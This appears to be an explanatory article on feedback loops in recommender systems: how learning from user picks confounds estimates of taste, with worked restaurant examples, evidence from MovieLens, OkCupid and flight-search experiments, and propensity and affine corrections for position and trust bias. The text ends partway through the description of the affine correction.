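# Feedback loops when an AI system chooses the options and learns from the picks

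## How a system that offers options and learns from picks forms a loop

A recommender system is software that selects a few items, such as films, products, songs, news posts or places to eat, from a large catalogue and shows them to a person. Most such systems also learn from how people respond. If someone opens one film and ignores the other nine, the software treats the click as evidence of taste and slightly changes the next selection. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, call this a feedback loop, in which people's choices determine the system's training data and the system's output influences their later choices.

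The loop occurs wherever the same software chooses what people see and learns from how they respond. A social media feed orders posts and learns from the ones people open. An online shop puts some products on the first page and learns from clicks and purchases. A search engine ranks its results and learns from the links people follow, most of which are near the top. An AI assistant that offers three drafts of a letter, or several plans for a trip, can learn from the one the user keeps.

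In each case the options that a user sees at one moment, with any ranks, labels or scores attached, make up a *menu*. (In what follows a menu is a list of restaurants, not of dishes.)

### The four steps

Suppose Nora asks an assistant on her phone where to have dinner on Friday. Such assistants are already available. Google's *AI Mode in Search gets new agentic features and expands globally* describes one that draws on a user's earlier conversations and on the places they have searched for or tapped in Maps. A request for a quick lunch spot may then bring up Italian places with outdoor seating for someone whose history suggests they like them. Google's Ask Maps also finds restaurants, and *Ask Maps gets more helpful with food ordering and more* (Daniel, 2026) announced that it now handles food orders too.

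*The system forms an estimate.* Each restaurant has a true value to Nora, θ, which is how much it is worth to her when judged without any signal from the system. The assistant has no access to θ, so it predicts θ from Nora's past behaviour and perhaps from that of people who resemble her. Its current prediction is the system estimate, m. Nora once asked about fresh pasta, so m is somewhat higher for a trattoria near her office than for a noodle bar across the street.

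*The system builds a menu.* The simplest rule, used in the model by Barlacchi and colleagues, is to take the options with the highest estimates and list them in descending order. The trattoria comes first, labeled "top pick for you", and the noodle bar comes second. Nora never sees m, but the order and the label partly reveal it.

*The user picks.* Nora has walked past the noodle bar, and a colleague once praised the trattoria. She weighs her own impressions and whatever she infers from the list, then goes to the trattoria.

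*The system updates.* The assistant records the pick and raises m for the trattoria, and possibly for Italian food in general. If Nora rates the meal afterwards, the assistant records the rating too. *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2022) disputes developers' usual assumption that such a rating depends only on the meal. Next Friday the cycle starts again from the new estimates.

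Other accounts divide the cycle differently. The survey *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) has three stages: collecting data from users, learning a model from the data, and serving results back to users. Making the pick a separate step leaves room for Nora's reasoning about why she is looking at these restaurants and not others, which a diagram of data flows can easily omit.

### From picks to values: the logit model

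To learn from picks, a system needs a rule that connects an option's value with how often people choose it. The standard rule is the *logit model*. The textbook *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* (2009) derives it by splitting each option's value into a part the researcher can model and a part the researcher treats as random, such as the effect of the person's mood or the weather. The person chooses the option with the highest total. The derivation assumes that the random parts are independent and follow a bell-like curve called the extreme value, or Gumbel, distribution. An option's chance of being chosen is then e (about 2.72) raised to the power of the modeled part of its value, divided by the sum of the same quantity for every option on the menu.

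With two options the arithmetic is short. Let the trattoria be worth 1 to Nora and the noodle bar 0. Then

P(trattoria) = e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰) = 2.72 / 3.72 ≈ 0.73.

Nora goes to the trattoria on about 73 evenings in 100. Only the difference in value matters, so values of 5 and 4 would give the same 73 percent, and equal values would give 50. To learn from her picks, the system reverses this calculation. If Nora chooses the trattoria 73 times in 100, it takes the natural logarithm of 73/27, which is roughly 1, and estimates that the trattoria is worth one unit more to her than the alternative.

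If a sushi counter also worth 0 is added, the shares become about 58, 21 and 21 percent, but the trattoria is still 2.7 times as likely to be picked as the noodle bar. *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* (Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson, 2021) states the general property, known as the independence of irrelevant alternatives: the relative chances of two options stay the same whatever else is on the menu.

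That property assumes that adding or removing an option changes what Nora can have but never what she thinks of the remaining options. For a vending machine, this may be close enough to true. But McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2018), in *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture*, point out that principles of this kind implicitly assume the choice context holds no relevant information, when it may hold information "that would be irrational to ignore". Kamenica (2008), in *Contextual Inference in Markets*, argues that the range of products firms choose to sell conveys something about what is worth buying, and that sensible consumers who use this information will break the textbook rules of choice.

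### Why a selected menu carries information

A user can conclude more from a recommender's menu than from a shop's shelf, because the recommender selects its options specifically to fit the user. Some invented numbers show how much a user can reasonably conclude from the menu.

Nora's city has 100 restaurants, and she would enjoy 20 of them. She knows that proportion but not which ones they are, so she starts by giving any unfamiliar restaurant a 20 percent chance of being one she would enjoy. The assistant lists ten. A restaurant she would enjoy has a 30 percent chance of making the list, and one she would not has a 5 percent chance. On average, then, the list holds six places she would enjoy (30 percent of 20) and four she would not (5 percent of 80). Once Nora learns that a restaurant is on the list, she should raise her guess from 20 percent to 60 percent, even if she has read nothing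 about its food.

The restaurants left off the list look slightly worse as a result. Of the 90 that remain, 14 suit her, or about 16 percent.

Suppose instead that the assistant picks ten restaurants at random and Nora knows it. Every restaurant has the same 10 percent chance of appearing, so the list holds on average two she would enjoy and eight she would not, and her estimate of the chance that she would enjoy any one of them stays at 20 percent. She may still discover a restaurant this way, but seeing it on the list gives her no reason to think she is more likely to enjoy it. The same is true if restaurants pay to be listed and their ability to pay is unrelated to her taste.

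How much Nora should change her guess that a listed restaurant is suitable depends on how well the assistant selects. If suitable restaurants had a 12 percent chance of appearing on the list and unsuitable ones had a 9.5 percent chance, a listed restaurant would have only a 24 percent chance of being suitable. A user who thinks a mediocre assistant is as accurate as a good one will trust its list too much. The right change also depends on what the user already knows. Nora has nothing to learn from the list about a restaurant where she eats every week.

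### Noticing an option and thinking better of it

A menu can therefore change a pick in two ways. The *exposure effect* is the change that comes from noticing an option at all. If Nora had never heard of the trattoria, the list made her visit possible. The *information effect* is the change that comes from what she concludes about an option because the system offered it, ranked it high or gave it a good score. If she already knew both restaurants and the words "top pick for you" led her to choose the trattoria, that was an information effect. The distinction comes from *The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Kluver and colleagues, 2022), which reports an experiment on the film site MovieLens where recommendations raised viewing by more than exposure alone did.

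The exposure and information effects cause different problems for a system that learns from picks. Exposure limits which comparisons the data contain. If Nora doesn't pick a restaurant that was never on her screen, the system should not count that as dislike. It can avoid the crudest version of this mistake by checking its log of what it displayed, but it's harder to establish what she actually looked at. The information effect changes the comparison itself. When Nora looks at two restaurants and judges one better, part of that judgement came from the system, and a log of displays and clicks doesn't record which part.

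Formal models of the loop often don't separate the attention a recommendation draws to an item from the information it gives about the item's quality. In the simulation in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017), users multiply what they know of their own preference by a factor that falls with rank, so that second place counts for about 57 percent of first. The factor could stand for limited attention or for trust in the ranking, and the model works the same either way. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, a study of Netflix, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) give each recommended title a "bonus" in a logit-style model, and say explicitly that the bonus covers both greater consideration and information about quality. The model in *Human Interaction with Recommendation Systems*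 (Schmit and Riquelme, 2017) comes closest to a pure information effect. Its users can see every item, treat the platform's score as a stand-in for the item's quality, add their own private preference and choose the item with the highest total.

A single term like the Netflix bonus is often enough to predict what people will choose. It is less useful for learning what they like, because noticing a restaurant and trusting the system about it have different implications for θ.

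### Confounding

If the two restaurants are worth exactly the same to Nora, but the "top pick" label raises her judgement of the trattoria by one unit, the logit formula again gives 73 evenings in 100 on which she picks the trattoria. This record of picks is identical to the one that a real difference in taste would have produced, so a *naive learner*, meaning a system that interprets picks as if the menu gave the user no information, will wrongly conclude that the trattoria is worth one unit more to her.

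This is *confounding*, a mixing of causes. The system's earlier estimate shaped the menu, and the menu shaped the pick, so the pick does not reflect preference alone. Chaney and colleagues call the general problem algorithmic confounding, and say the main difficulty is telling which interactions come from users' true preferences and which come from the recommendations.

Confounding can occur even when users infer nothing from the menu. Wang (2026), in *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus*, shows this with a food delivery platform. Half the users prefer a sushi restaurant, Aki, and the other half prefer a pizzeria, Bella Napoli. A new upmarket sushi place, Chiyo, joins the platform, but nobody orders from it, and seeing it doesn't change anyone's choice. The platform shows Chiyo to 90 percent of the sushi lovers and only 10 percent of the pizza lovers. An analyst who compares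 the feeds finds that Aki gets 90 percent of orders when Chiyo is displayed and 10 percent when it is not, and might well conclude that Chiyo's high prices make Aki look attractive. The difference arises only because the platform showed the two feeds to different people.

Wang also proves that any pattern of choices could come from perfectly consistent people if the menus reached them in the right way. The pattern alone therefore can't show whether a menu influenced anyone. Tomlinson and colleagues find a practical case in hotel bookings, where many users see hotels that already match their tastes and then choose the cheapest. A model fitted to those bookings overestimates how much these users care about price.

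Wang's diners have fixed rankings and learn nothing from their feeds. Someone like Nora, who learns from her feed, faces the information effect as well as this selection problem.

### How much is echo?

The central question is how much of a preference the system has learned was shaped by the options it offered. *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Sinha, Gleich and Ramani, 2017) tries to determine whether a given rating followed a recommendation or reflected an intrinsic preference, using a single snapshot of users' ratings. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) extends the concern to chat assistants, where a user's next request may partly reflect the assistant's previous replies.

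Zielnicki and colleagues compare how likely a Netflix user is to watch a title recommended to them with how likely an average user is to watch it without a recommendation. They attribute 51.3 percent of the gap to taste the targeted users already had, 6.8 percent to the increase in viewing a recommendation would produce with any user, and 41.9 percent to the extra increase it produces with users who are a good match. By this estimate, recommendations account for nearly half of the gap. But the model infers a user's taste from past viewing, which was partly shaped by recommendations, so some of the 51.3 percent may also be due to earlier recommendations.

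Repetition makes the question hard. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) gives an example with two users, one who likes drama and horror and another who likes drama and science fiction. The system happens to recommend dramas to both. They rate the dramas highly, so it recommends more, and in time it treats the two users as having the same taste. Their ratings are honest, but the system never collected the ones that would have told them apart. In the worst case, a wrong estimate keeps producing data that support it.

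After a year of Friday picks, the assistant's records suggest that Nora loves Italian food. She may, or she may have sensibly followed a list that put Italian food first. To tell which, we would need to know what she would have picked without the assistant's signal.

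## What users conclude from the options they are shown

To find out how much of Nora's apparent taste for Italian food came from her assistant, we need to know how far the assistant's list moves her opinion of a restaurant. In a simple model, her opinion is a weighted average of her own impression, from walking past the place or hearing about it, and the system's signal, which may be a displayed score, a position on the list or just being included in it. The *signal weight*, k, is the share of her opinion that comes from the signal. It is 0 if she ignores the system and 1 if she relies on nothing else.

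### A formula for the signal weight

Call Nora's own impression x and the system's signal s. Her belief about the restaurant is then

belief = (1 − k)x + ks.

Both x and s are imperfect guides to the true value θ. Suppose each is right on average and that their errors are independent. Write V_own and V_signal for the variances of those errors (a variance is the square of the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical size of an error). The variance of the error in Nora's belief is

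(1 − k)² V_own + k² V_signal.

She wants this to be as small as possible. Setting its derivative with respect to k to zero gives (1 − k) V_own = k V_signal, and therefore

k = V_own / (V_own + V_signal).

Suppose Nora expects to rate the trattoria 6 out of 10, with a standard deviation of 2. The assistant shows her a predicted score of 8, with a standard deviation of 1. The variances are 4 and 1, so the weight on the assistant's score is k = 4/5 = 0.8, and her estimate becomes 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 8 = 7.6. Its standard deviation is about 0.9, so she is slightly more certain than she would be if she relied on the assistant's score alone.

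If she had eaten at the trattoria a dozen times and her standard deviation were 0.5, k would be 0.2 and the same score would move her estimate only to 6.4. If she knew as little as before but the assistant's score were only as precise as her own guess, k would be 0.5 and her estimate would be 7.

A careful user would choose this weight, but real users may choose another. Nora has to guess how accurate the assistant is. If the standard deviation of its errors is really 3 and she thinks it is 1, she will give the score a weight of 0.8 when the weight should be about 0.3. The errors may also not be independent. If the colleague who praised the trattoria found it through the same app, Nora is counting one source twice.

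### The MovieLens experiment

The best field evidence on how recommendations change beliefs comes from MovieLens, a noncommercial site where members rate films and get predictions of how they would rate others. The site doesn't stream films, so it has no obvious reason to promote one over another. Aridor and colleagues ran an experiment there using an economic model close to the one above, in which members are unsure how much they would like a film and a recommendation is a noisy signal of that.

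For each member, the researchers took the 750 unwatched films with the highest predicted ratings and sorted them by prediction into 250 groups of three, so the films in each group had similar predicted ratings. They then randomly assigned one film from each group to a control set, one to an exposure-only set and one to a recommendation set.

Films in the exposure-only set could appear in a survey that members received when they visited the site. Members saw a film's title and poster and said whether they had seen it. If they hadn't, they said what rating they expected to give it and how sure they were. Films in the recommendation set could appear both in the survey and among the eight "top picks" at the top of the home page. Control films appeared in neither place. Many films came up in two successive surveys, so the researchers could compare a member's expectation before and after a recommendation.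 The study ran from the end of March to the end of October 2021. Of 4,572 members invited, 1,452 enrolled, and the main analysis covers 1,006 of them.

The table shows the share of films that members watched, for groups in which at least one film reached the survey or the top picks.

| How the researchers counted a viewing | Control | Exposure only | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: film earlier marked unseen, or viewing date reported | 1.2% | 1.4% | 3.2% |
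| Loose: any rating entered during the study | 1.2% | 2.3% | 3.6% |

On the strict count, exposure added 0.2 percentage points and recommendation added another 1.8. (The paper's introduction describes the 1.8 points as a gain over the control group, which would make the last figure 3.0 percent, but in the regression it comes on top of the 0.2.)

Exposure accounts for a tenth of the total increase on the strict count and nearly half on the loose one. The counts probably differ because the survey asked people to rate films they had already seen, so the loose count included some old viewings. The strict count seems the better guide.

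Even so, the 1.8 points reflect more than the effect of information. The survey showed members a poster with no link. A top pick appeared at the top of the home page, perhaps on several visits, with a predicted rating and a link to a page with the trailer, cast and synopsis. Recommendation raised the chance that a member opened that page by 4.1 points, from a base of 1.6 percent, while exposure in the survey had no effect on it. Some of the extra viewing may have come from members noticing a film repeatedly, or from the convenience of the link, rather than from anything they concluded about the film's quality.

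### Whose beliefs moved, and for which films

If members treated a recommendation as information, their expectations should have moved toward the site's predicted rating. Aridor and colleagues found no clear movement on average. The gap between expectation and prediction narrowed by 0.015 stars on a five-star scale, which is within the margin of error.

The effect varied around this average depending on how sure members already were about a film, as the formula for k would lead us to expect. When they were very unsure, a recommendation brought their expectation closer to the prediction and made them a little more certain, but when they were already sure, it did neither. Members were less sure about films with few ratings on the site and about films that were not sequels, so a recommendation should have the most influence when both are true of a film.

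But these shifts were very small. For a member at the maximum level of uncertainty, the estimates imply that the gap shrank by about 0.055 stars. In the same data, members were about one percentage point more likely to watch a film if they expected to like it by one star more. A shift of 0.055 stars would add roughly 0.05 percentage points to the chance of viewing, and the fall in uncertainty would add about as much again. Together, these effects would explain about 0.1 points of the observed 1.8-point increase.

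Information may matter more than this result suggests, because the second survey asked only about films the member had still not watched. It therefore missed the people whom the recommendation had persuaded most. Recommendations led members to watch only about two extra films in a hundred, so members could have changed their minds completely about those two without much effect on the average for the other 98. Aridor and colleagues call their test conservative for this reason. The experiment is strong evidence that a top pick increases viewing much more than a single glimpse of a poster does, but weaker evidence that changed beliefs are the reason.

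Members who opened a film's details page between surveys ended up about 0.19 stars closer to the predicted rating. They chose to open it, so this is a correlation, but it suggests that recommendations influence people partly by prompting them to look into a film for themselves. If Nora reads a trattoria's menu because the assistant listed it, her impression of the place is better informed, and her pick is better evidence of her taste than if she had simply trusted the list.

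The team revised the paper in December 2024 under a new title, *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations*. The revised abstract still ranks information above exposure but gives no figures for either. It adds that beliefs drive viewing particularly among less experienced consumers. The 2026 reissue by the Centre for Economic Policy Research keeps that conclusion. The percentages above therefore come from the 2022 text.

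The finding about experience fits the formula, since people who know less have a larger V_own. But the study included only members who had rated more than 100 films, so even its less experienced members were fairly experienced. Complete newcomers would not necessarily rely on recommendations more than these members did, because the site also has less data on newcomers, and less accurate predictions should get less weight.

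### How much weight a prediction deserves

Whether a large k would be a mistake depends on whether the person or the system predicts better. MovieLens later collected the data needed to compare them. From March 2023 to May 2024, the site showed members an extra row of eight films on its home page and asked how they expected to rate the ones they hadn't seen (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2024, *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset*).

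Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, compared these guesses with ratings the same members entered at least a day later. The members were good judges of their own taste. Their guesses had a correlation of 0.69 with the later ratings, versus 0.34 for MovieLens's predictions and 0.54 to 0.59 for recommenders the researchers trained.

Their figures also allow a rough estimate of k. Members' guesses missed the later rating by 0.61 stars on average, and the best of the machine forecasts missed by 0.72. If we use the squares of those misses in place of the variances, then

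k = 0.61² / (0.61² + 0.72²) ≈ 0.42.

The right weight on the prediction is probably lower. Some errors, such as those caused by the viewer's mood on the night, affect both forecasts, and removing them would make the member's advantage look larger. So for a typical film in this sample, a member's own impression deserves more weight than the prediction, the opposite of Nora's case with k = 0.8.

The sample is small and unusual, with 551 guesses from 277 members. Members left 98.8 percent of the prompts unanswered, and the sample includes only films that people went on to watch and rate. The members' advantage also depended on the task. Chen and colleagues compared pairs of films that a member later rated differently. The members' guesses put the two films in the right order 72 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for MovieLens and 64 to 67 percent for the trained recommenders. The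 difference between the members and the trained recommenders was not statistically significant. On old films with many ratings, the automated predictions were as good as the members' guesses or better.

So no single k is right for a whole menu. People can form their own impression of a film from its trailer, cast and reputation. Nora has much less information about a restaurant she has never heard of, so a weight of 0.8 may be sensible there.

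### False scores on OkCupid

On MovieLens, films with high predicted ratings were usually ones the member had some reason to like. A site can separate the effect of a score from the quality it normally reflects by displaying a false score, as the dating site OkCupid did.

OkCupid calculates a "match percentage" for pairs of users, which correlated with how often people messaged each other and how long they talked. In *We Experiment On Human Beings!*, a post on the company's blog, Rudder (2014) admits worrying that the percentage worked only because the site told people it did. To test this, the company told pairs whose real match was 30 percent that it was 90 percent. These users sent more first messages than badly matched pairs who saw the true figure. They were also more likely to exchange four messages, which OkCupid counted as a real conversation.

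The company also ran the test in reverse, telling well-matched pairs that they were a bad match. Pairs were most likely to have a conversation when they were a good match and were told so. Rudder concluded that when only one of these conditions held, "the mere myth of compatibility works just as well as the truth".

Taken literally, that remark implies a value for k. Suppose a 30 percent match displayed as 90 does as well as a 90 percent match displayed as 30, and suppose users' own impressions follow the true percentage. Then

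(1 − k) × 30 + k × 90 = (1 − k) × 90 + k × 30,

which gives k = 0.5. Users probably can't judge the true percentage that well from a few photos and a profile. If their impressions follow it only loosely, a smaller k would produce the same result.

This is little more than a guess, because the evidence is thin. Rudder gives no sample size or margin of error. Both people in a pair saw the false score, so each person's replies reflected the other's friendliness as well as the score. Rudder does not explain whether a higher score also moved people up each other's search results, in which case exposure accounted for part of the effect. Four messages show that two people gave each other a chance, not that they liked each other. One reader made this objection under the post, recalling polite exchanges and dull dates with people the site had scored above 90 percent.

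The direction of the effect is still informative, since a false score cannot have helped people by being accurate. The effect also weakens the company's usual evidence for its algorithm. If displaying a 90 percent match makes conversations more likely, then the correlation between match percentages and conversations is partly caused by displaying the percentages.

### Decoys among the recommendations

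Users may also judge an option by comparing it with the others shown. Suppose the trattoria costs $30 and is 10 minutes away, while the noodle bar costs $15 and is 25 minutes away. A second Italian restaurant costs $35 and is 15 minutes away, so it is worse than the trattoria in both respects but still closer than the noodle bar. Nora has no reason to choose this second restaurant, which is called a *decoy*. Yet many laboratory experiments have found that adding a decoy makes people more likely to choose the similar, better option, called the target. Psychologists call this the attraction effect. The logit model rules it out because the model implies independence of irrelevant alternatives.

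*The Decoy Effect and Recommendation Systems*, by Mousavi, Adamopoulos and Bockstedt, reports a randomized laboratory experiment that tested whether this also happens with recommendations. A decoy increased demand for the target when the recommendations were not personalized, as in the older research, but reduced it when they were.

They propose that people expect a personalized recommendation to be reliable, so a plainly inferior option makes them trust the system less. When Nora sees an overpriced Italian restaurant on a list that is supposed to suit her, she raises her estimate of V_signal in the formula and gives the whole list less weight. She doesn't expect a list meant for everybody to suit her, so there the bad option only makes the trattoria look good by comparison. However, a loss of trust should hurt every option on the list, not just the target. If the target suffers most, users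 may think less of it because it resembles the decoy.

*No Evidence of Attraction Effect Among Recommended Options* (Rafai, Babutsidze and colleagues, 2021) reports a much larger field experiment, which found no sign of the ordinary attraction effect. The experiment ran on a flight search site that highlighted the cheapest and the fastest itineraries above its results. For some users, the site also highlighted a third itinerary, a decoy for one of the two. The main analysis covers 146,851 searches in 2019 by about 44,000 users, identified by browser.

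About 17 percent of users selected at least one flight, and about 5 percent selected the cheapest or fastest itinerary, whether or not they saw a decoy. Among users who saw a decoy, about 2 percent chose the itinerary it was meant to help and about 2 percent chose the other one. With so much data, these results are evidence against an effect. The researchers calculated that the results on overall selections were about 47 times as likely if decoys did nothing as under the effect sizes they considered plausible.

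The one exception was departures more than 28 days ahead, for which 2.26 percent of users chose the target and 1.72 percent chose its competitor. For departures sooner than that, more users chose the competitor. Rafai and colleagues made twelve such comparisons across types of search, so one apparent success by luck would not be surprising.

Decoys may work in the laboratory and not here because flights differ from the usual laboratory options in ways that matter for k. Price and duration are printed on the screen, so users can judge both without the site's help and can check whether the itinerary marked "cheapest" is the cheapest. Users also had a list of about 38 itineraries to look through, and the decoy was already on it. In roughly three quarters of the searches that led to a selection, the user chose neither the cheapest nor the fastest highlighted flight.

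The flight result is a reason not to assume that the boost seen in the laboratory for targets in non-personalized lists also occurs in real shopping. It is less relevant to the finding about personalized lists, because the site chose its highlights by price and speed and did not claim to know the user's taste.

### Inclusion, rank and score

A menu can reveal the system's estimate of each option at three levels of detail. Inclusion shows that an option passed some cutoff, rank shows how it compares with the others on the list, and a score shows the estimate itself or something close to it.

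Showing a user more detail about an option can lower her opinion of it. Nora's first guess was 6, with a standard deviation of 2. Suppose the assistant lists only restaurants with a predicted score above 7, and Nora knows this but sees no scores. Based on her first guess, she would expect listed restaurants to have an average score of about 8.5, so finding the trattoria on the list should raise her belief to about 8.0. If the assistant then shows her that the score is 8, her belief falls to 7.6, because she now knows the score isn't a 9 or a 10. She also becomes more certain, and the standard deviation of her belief falls from 1.3 to 0.9. If she searches the list for a restaurant and doesn't find it, her belief about that restaurant should drop to about 5.0.

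Of the three, the score has the clearest evidence that users treat it as information, because OkCupid changed the number without changing the people it described. The evidence on inclusion comes from a better experiment but is harder to interpret. Becoming a top pick at MovieLens more than doubled viewing compared with exposure alone, but top picks also had a prominent position, a predicted rating and a link. The measured effect on beliefs was small and limited to films that members were unsure about.

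The effect of rank is the hardest to judge from these studies, since none of them changed only the order of a list. Search engine researchers use the term *trust bias* for the extra clicks that come from trusting the order, and separating these from clicks that come from attention requires separate methods. Unlike a score, rank also doesn't show how good an option is, since the best of ten poor restaurants still comes first.

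How much weight users should give a score depends on what it measures. Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto (2025) compared markets with and without displayed ratings in a large preregistered online experiment. When consumers agreed on which product was better, ratings steered them toward it and made them better off. When tastes differed, ratings did not help, but filtered ratings and algorithmic recommendations did.

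A 4.6-star average from the whole city may measure the city's opinion precisely and still be a poor guide to whether Nora would enjoy the trattoria, because for her the variance of that signal includes the spread of other people's tastes. A prediction made for her personally avoids this problem in principle, so it can justify a larger k. But if the two numbers look alike on her screen, she may well give them the same weight.

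## How the system's signal enters its preference estimates

Nora can reasonably give the assistant's score a weight of 0.8, but her picks can still mislead an assistant that learns from them.

### Three distortions in a log of picks

The system estimate m affects the log by three routes, and each produces its own distortion.

One way the system's signal enters its preference estimates is by affecting which options are included. A low m keeps the noodle bar off the menu, so the log has no evidence about it. Researchers call this selection bias.

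The signal also enters through attention, an effect called position bias. A middling m puts the noodle bar eighth on the list, and Nora reads only the top four names, so in the log it wrongly looks as though she saw the noodle bar and passed it over.

The remaining route is through her judgement. A high m gives the trattoria a high score or first place, so she concludes that it is probably good. This can happen even if she reads every entry with equal care. The effect is called trust bias when the signal is the ranking.

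The true value θ affects Nora's pick through her own impression. It also shaped her earlier picks, from which the assistant computed m. Good restaurants therefore tend to have high scores, so when her picks follow the scores, the cause could be her own taste or the assistant's influence.

In *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank*, Gong, Ai and colleagues (2026) draw a similar causal diagram for search engines, with separate paths for exposure and trust. They point out that correcting for exposure alone leaves the trust path unchanged.

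### Weighting picks by the chance of being seen

Propensity weighting is the standard correction for uneven attention. Suppose Nora likes two restaurants equally and taps each one 40 percent of the times she reads its entry. She always reads the top entry but reads the fourth only half the time. Over 100 menus, the restaurant at the top gets 40 taps and the one in fourth place gets 20. If the learner counts each fourth-place tap twice, because Nora reads that entry half as often, both restaurants end up with 40.

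*Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016) was among the first papers to train search rankings this way. In *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work*, Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020) list the method's requirements: users must click as the model assumes, the analyst must know the chance that users look at each rank, and that chance must never be zero. A restaurant that the system never shows fails the last condition because it has no picks to weight.

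A restaurant that Nora has a 1 percent chance of seeing gets a weight of 100, so one lucky tap can dominate the estimate. Oosterhuis (2022) notes in *Reaching the End of Unbiasedness* that researchers usually cap such weights to make the estimate more stable, knowing that this brings back some of the bias.

*Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2025) adds that existing methods implicitly treat the log as if one "average" user had produced it. If Nora reads whole lists and her neighbor reads only the first line, the average weight for fourth place is too large for her taps and too small for his.

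### Two restaurants of equal value

Suppose now that the trattoria and the noodle bar are both worth exactly 6 to Nora, and that her own impressions are right on average. The assistant overestimates the trattoria. It displays a score of 8 for the trattoria and 6 for the noodle bar, and Nora reads both entries every Friday. With k = 0.8, her beliefs are

trattoria: 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 8 = 7.6

noodle bar: 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.

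If one point on this scale equals one unit in the logit model, then

P(trattoria) = e^1.6 / (e^1.6 + 1) = 4.95 / 5.95 ≈ 0.83.

She chose the trattoria on 83 percent of evenings. From that rate, a naive learner reverses the logit formula and estimates that the trattoria is worth 1.6 points more to her, although the true gap is zero. The estimate of her taste therefore includes 1.6 points of the two-point error in the assistant's scores.

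Propensity weighting doesn't change the estimate here, because Nora was certain to see both restaurants. Every pick has a weight of 1, and the share stays at 83 percent. Better data on what she looked at, such as eye tracking, wouldn't help either, because the distortion arose after she looked.

### Subtracting the signal

If the assistant knew k, it could undo the damage. The gap it infers from Nora's picks is the gap between her beliefs, which comes partly from true values and partly from displayed scores:

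inferred gap = (1 − k) × true gap + k × displayed gap.

Solving for the true gap gives

true gap = (inferred gap − k × displayed gap) / (1 − k).

In the example, this is (1.6 − 0.8 × 2) / 0.2 = 0, which is correct. But the answer depends heavily on k. The table applies the formula to the same picks and displayed scores, changing only the value of k that the assistant assumes.

| Assumed k | Estimated true gap |
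|---|---|
| 0 (the naive learner) | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −2.0 |

An assistant that assumes k is 0.9 would conclude that Nora much prefers the noodle bar, which she picks on one Friday in six.

The correction also magnifies noise. After 100 Fridays, the inferred gap of 1.6 has a standard error of about 0.27. Dividing by 0.2 multiplies that error by five, to about 1.3, so even with the right k, the estimate of the true gap could easily be off by two points. The assistant would need 25 times as many picks, collected over about 48 years, to bring the error back down to 0.27.

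Nora's picks carry little information about her taste because she gave her own impression a weight of only one fifth. The division doesn't lose any more of it, since it stretches the true gap and the noise by the same factor. An assistant that only has to rank restaurants can skip the division, as long as k is the same for all of them.

The weight a person gives the displayed score often differs between options. Suppose Nora knows the trattoria well and gives its score a weight of 0.2, but has never tried the noodle bar and gives its score a weight of 0.8. Both are still worth 6 to her, and this time the assistant displays an 8 for both. She now rates the trattoria 6.4 and the noodle bar 7.6, and picks the noodle bar 77 percent of the time. Her picks suggest that she prefers the noodle bar, even though both places are worth the same to her and have the same displayed score.

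The assistant can't tell which row of the table is right from these picks alone, because every row predicts the same 83 percent. It needs displayed scores that change for reasons unrelated to true value. If the trattoria's score dropped from 8 to 7 while its kitchen stayed the same, the gap between Nora's beliefs would fall from 1.6 to 0.8, and the assistant could infer that k = 0.8. If the score dropped because the chef had left, the fall in picks would reflect both the worse food and the lower score. Randomly varying the displayed scores is the cleanest way to separate the two effects.

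Adding more restaurants doesn't solve the problem if their scores always move with their true values. Suppose that for every pair of restaurants in the city, the gap the assistant infers from Nora's picks is 0.9 times the displayed gap. She may be giving the scores a weight of 0.9 while all the restaurants are equally good for her, or she may be ignoring scores that exaggerate her real preferences by about 11 percent. The assistant couldn't distinguish these cases from any number of further picks of the same kind.

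### Trust in a ranking

Search engines usually show results in order without scores, but the same problem occurs. *Addressing Trust Bias for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (Agarwal, Li and Bendersky, 2019) drops the assumption that every click marks a relevant result. In its model, users sometimes click on irrelevant results, more often near the top. The method uses click data to estimate how likely users are to look at a result and how likely they are to click on an irrelevant one. On three datasets of personal document searches, it produced better rankings than corrections for position bias alone.

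Vardasbi and colleagues showed that this model comes down to two numbers for each rank:

click probability = α × relevance + β.

Relevance is the probability that the user wants the result. For a result at a given rank, β is the chance that a user clicks on it if it is irrelevant, and α is how much that chance rises if it is relevant. Attention affects both numbers, because users must look at a result before they can click on it. Trust raises β for results near the top of the ranking.

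In one of their simulation settings, for example, users always look at the first result, and click on it 98 percent of the time if it is relevant and 65 percent if it is not. They look at the second result half the time, and when they do, they click on it 97 percent of the time if it is relevant and about 33 percent if it is not. This gives the following overall chances of a click.

| | First place | Second place |
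|---|---|---|
| Relevant result | 98% | 48.5% |
| Irrelevant result | 65% | 16.25% |

In this setting an irrelevant result in first place gets more clicks than a relevant one in second.

The table also illustrates why no propensity weighting can remove trust bias, as Vardasbi and colleagues proved. A fair method should rate two equally relevant results the same wherever they appear. If both results are relevant, a click in second place must count about twice as much as a click in first, because 98 is about twice 48.5. If both are irrelevant, it must count four times as much. The learner has to choose one weight before it knows which case it is in, so the weight will be wrong in at least one case unless the two ratios happen to be equal. If there are no wrong clicks, β is zero, so the second ratio disappears and ordinary weighting works.

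Their solution is the *affine correction*. (An affine function multiplies a number and then adds a constant, as in the formula above.) It subtracts before it divides:

estimated relevance = (click − β) / α,

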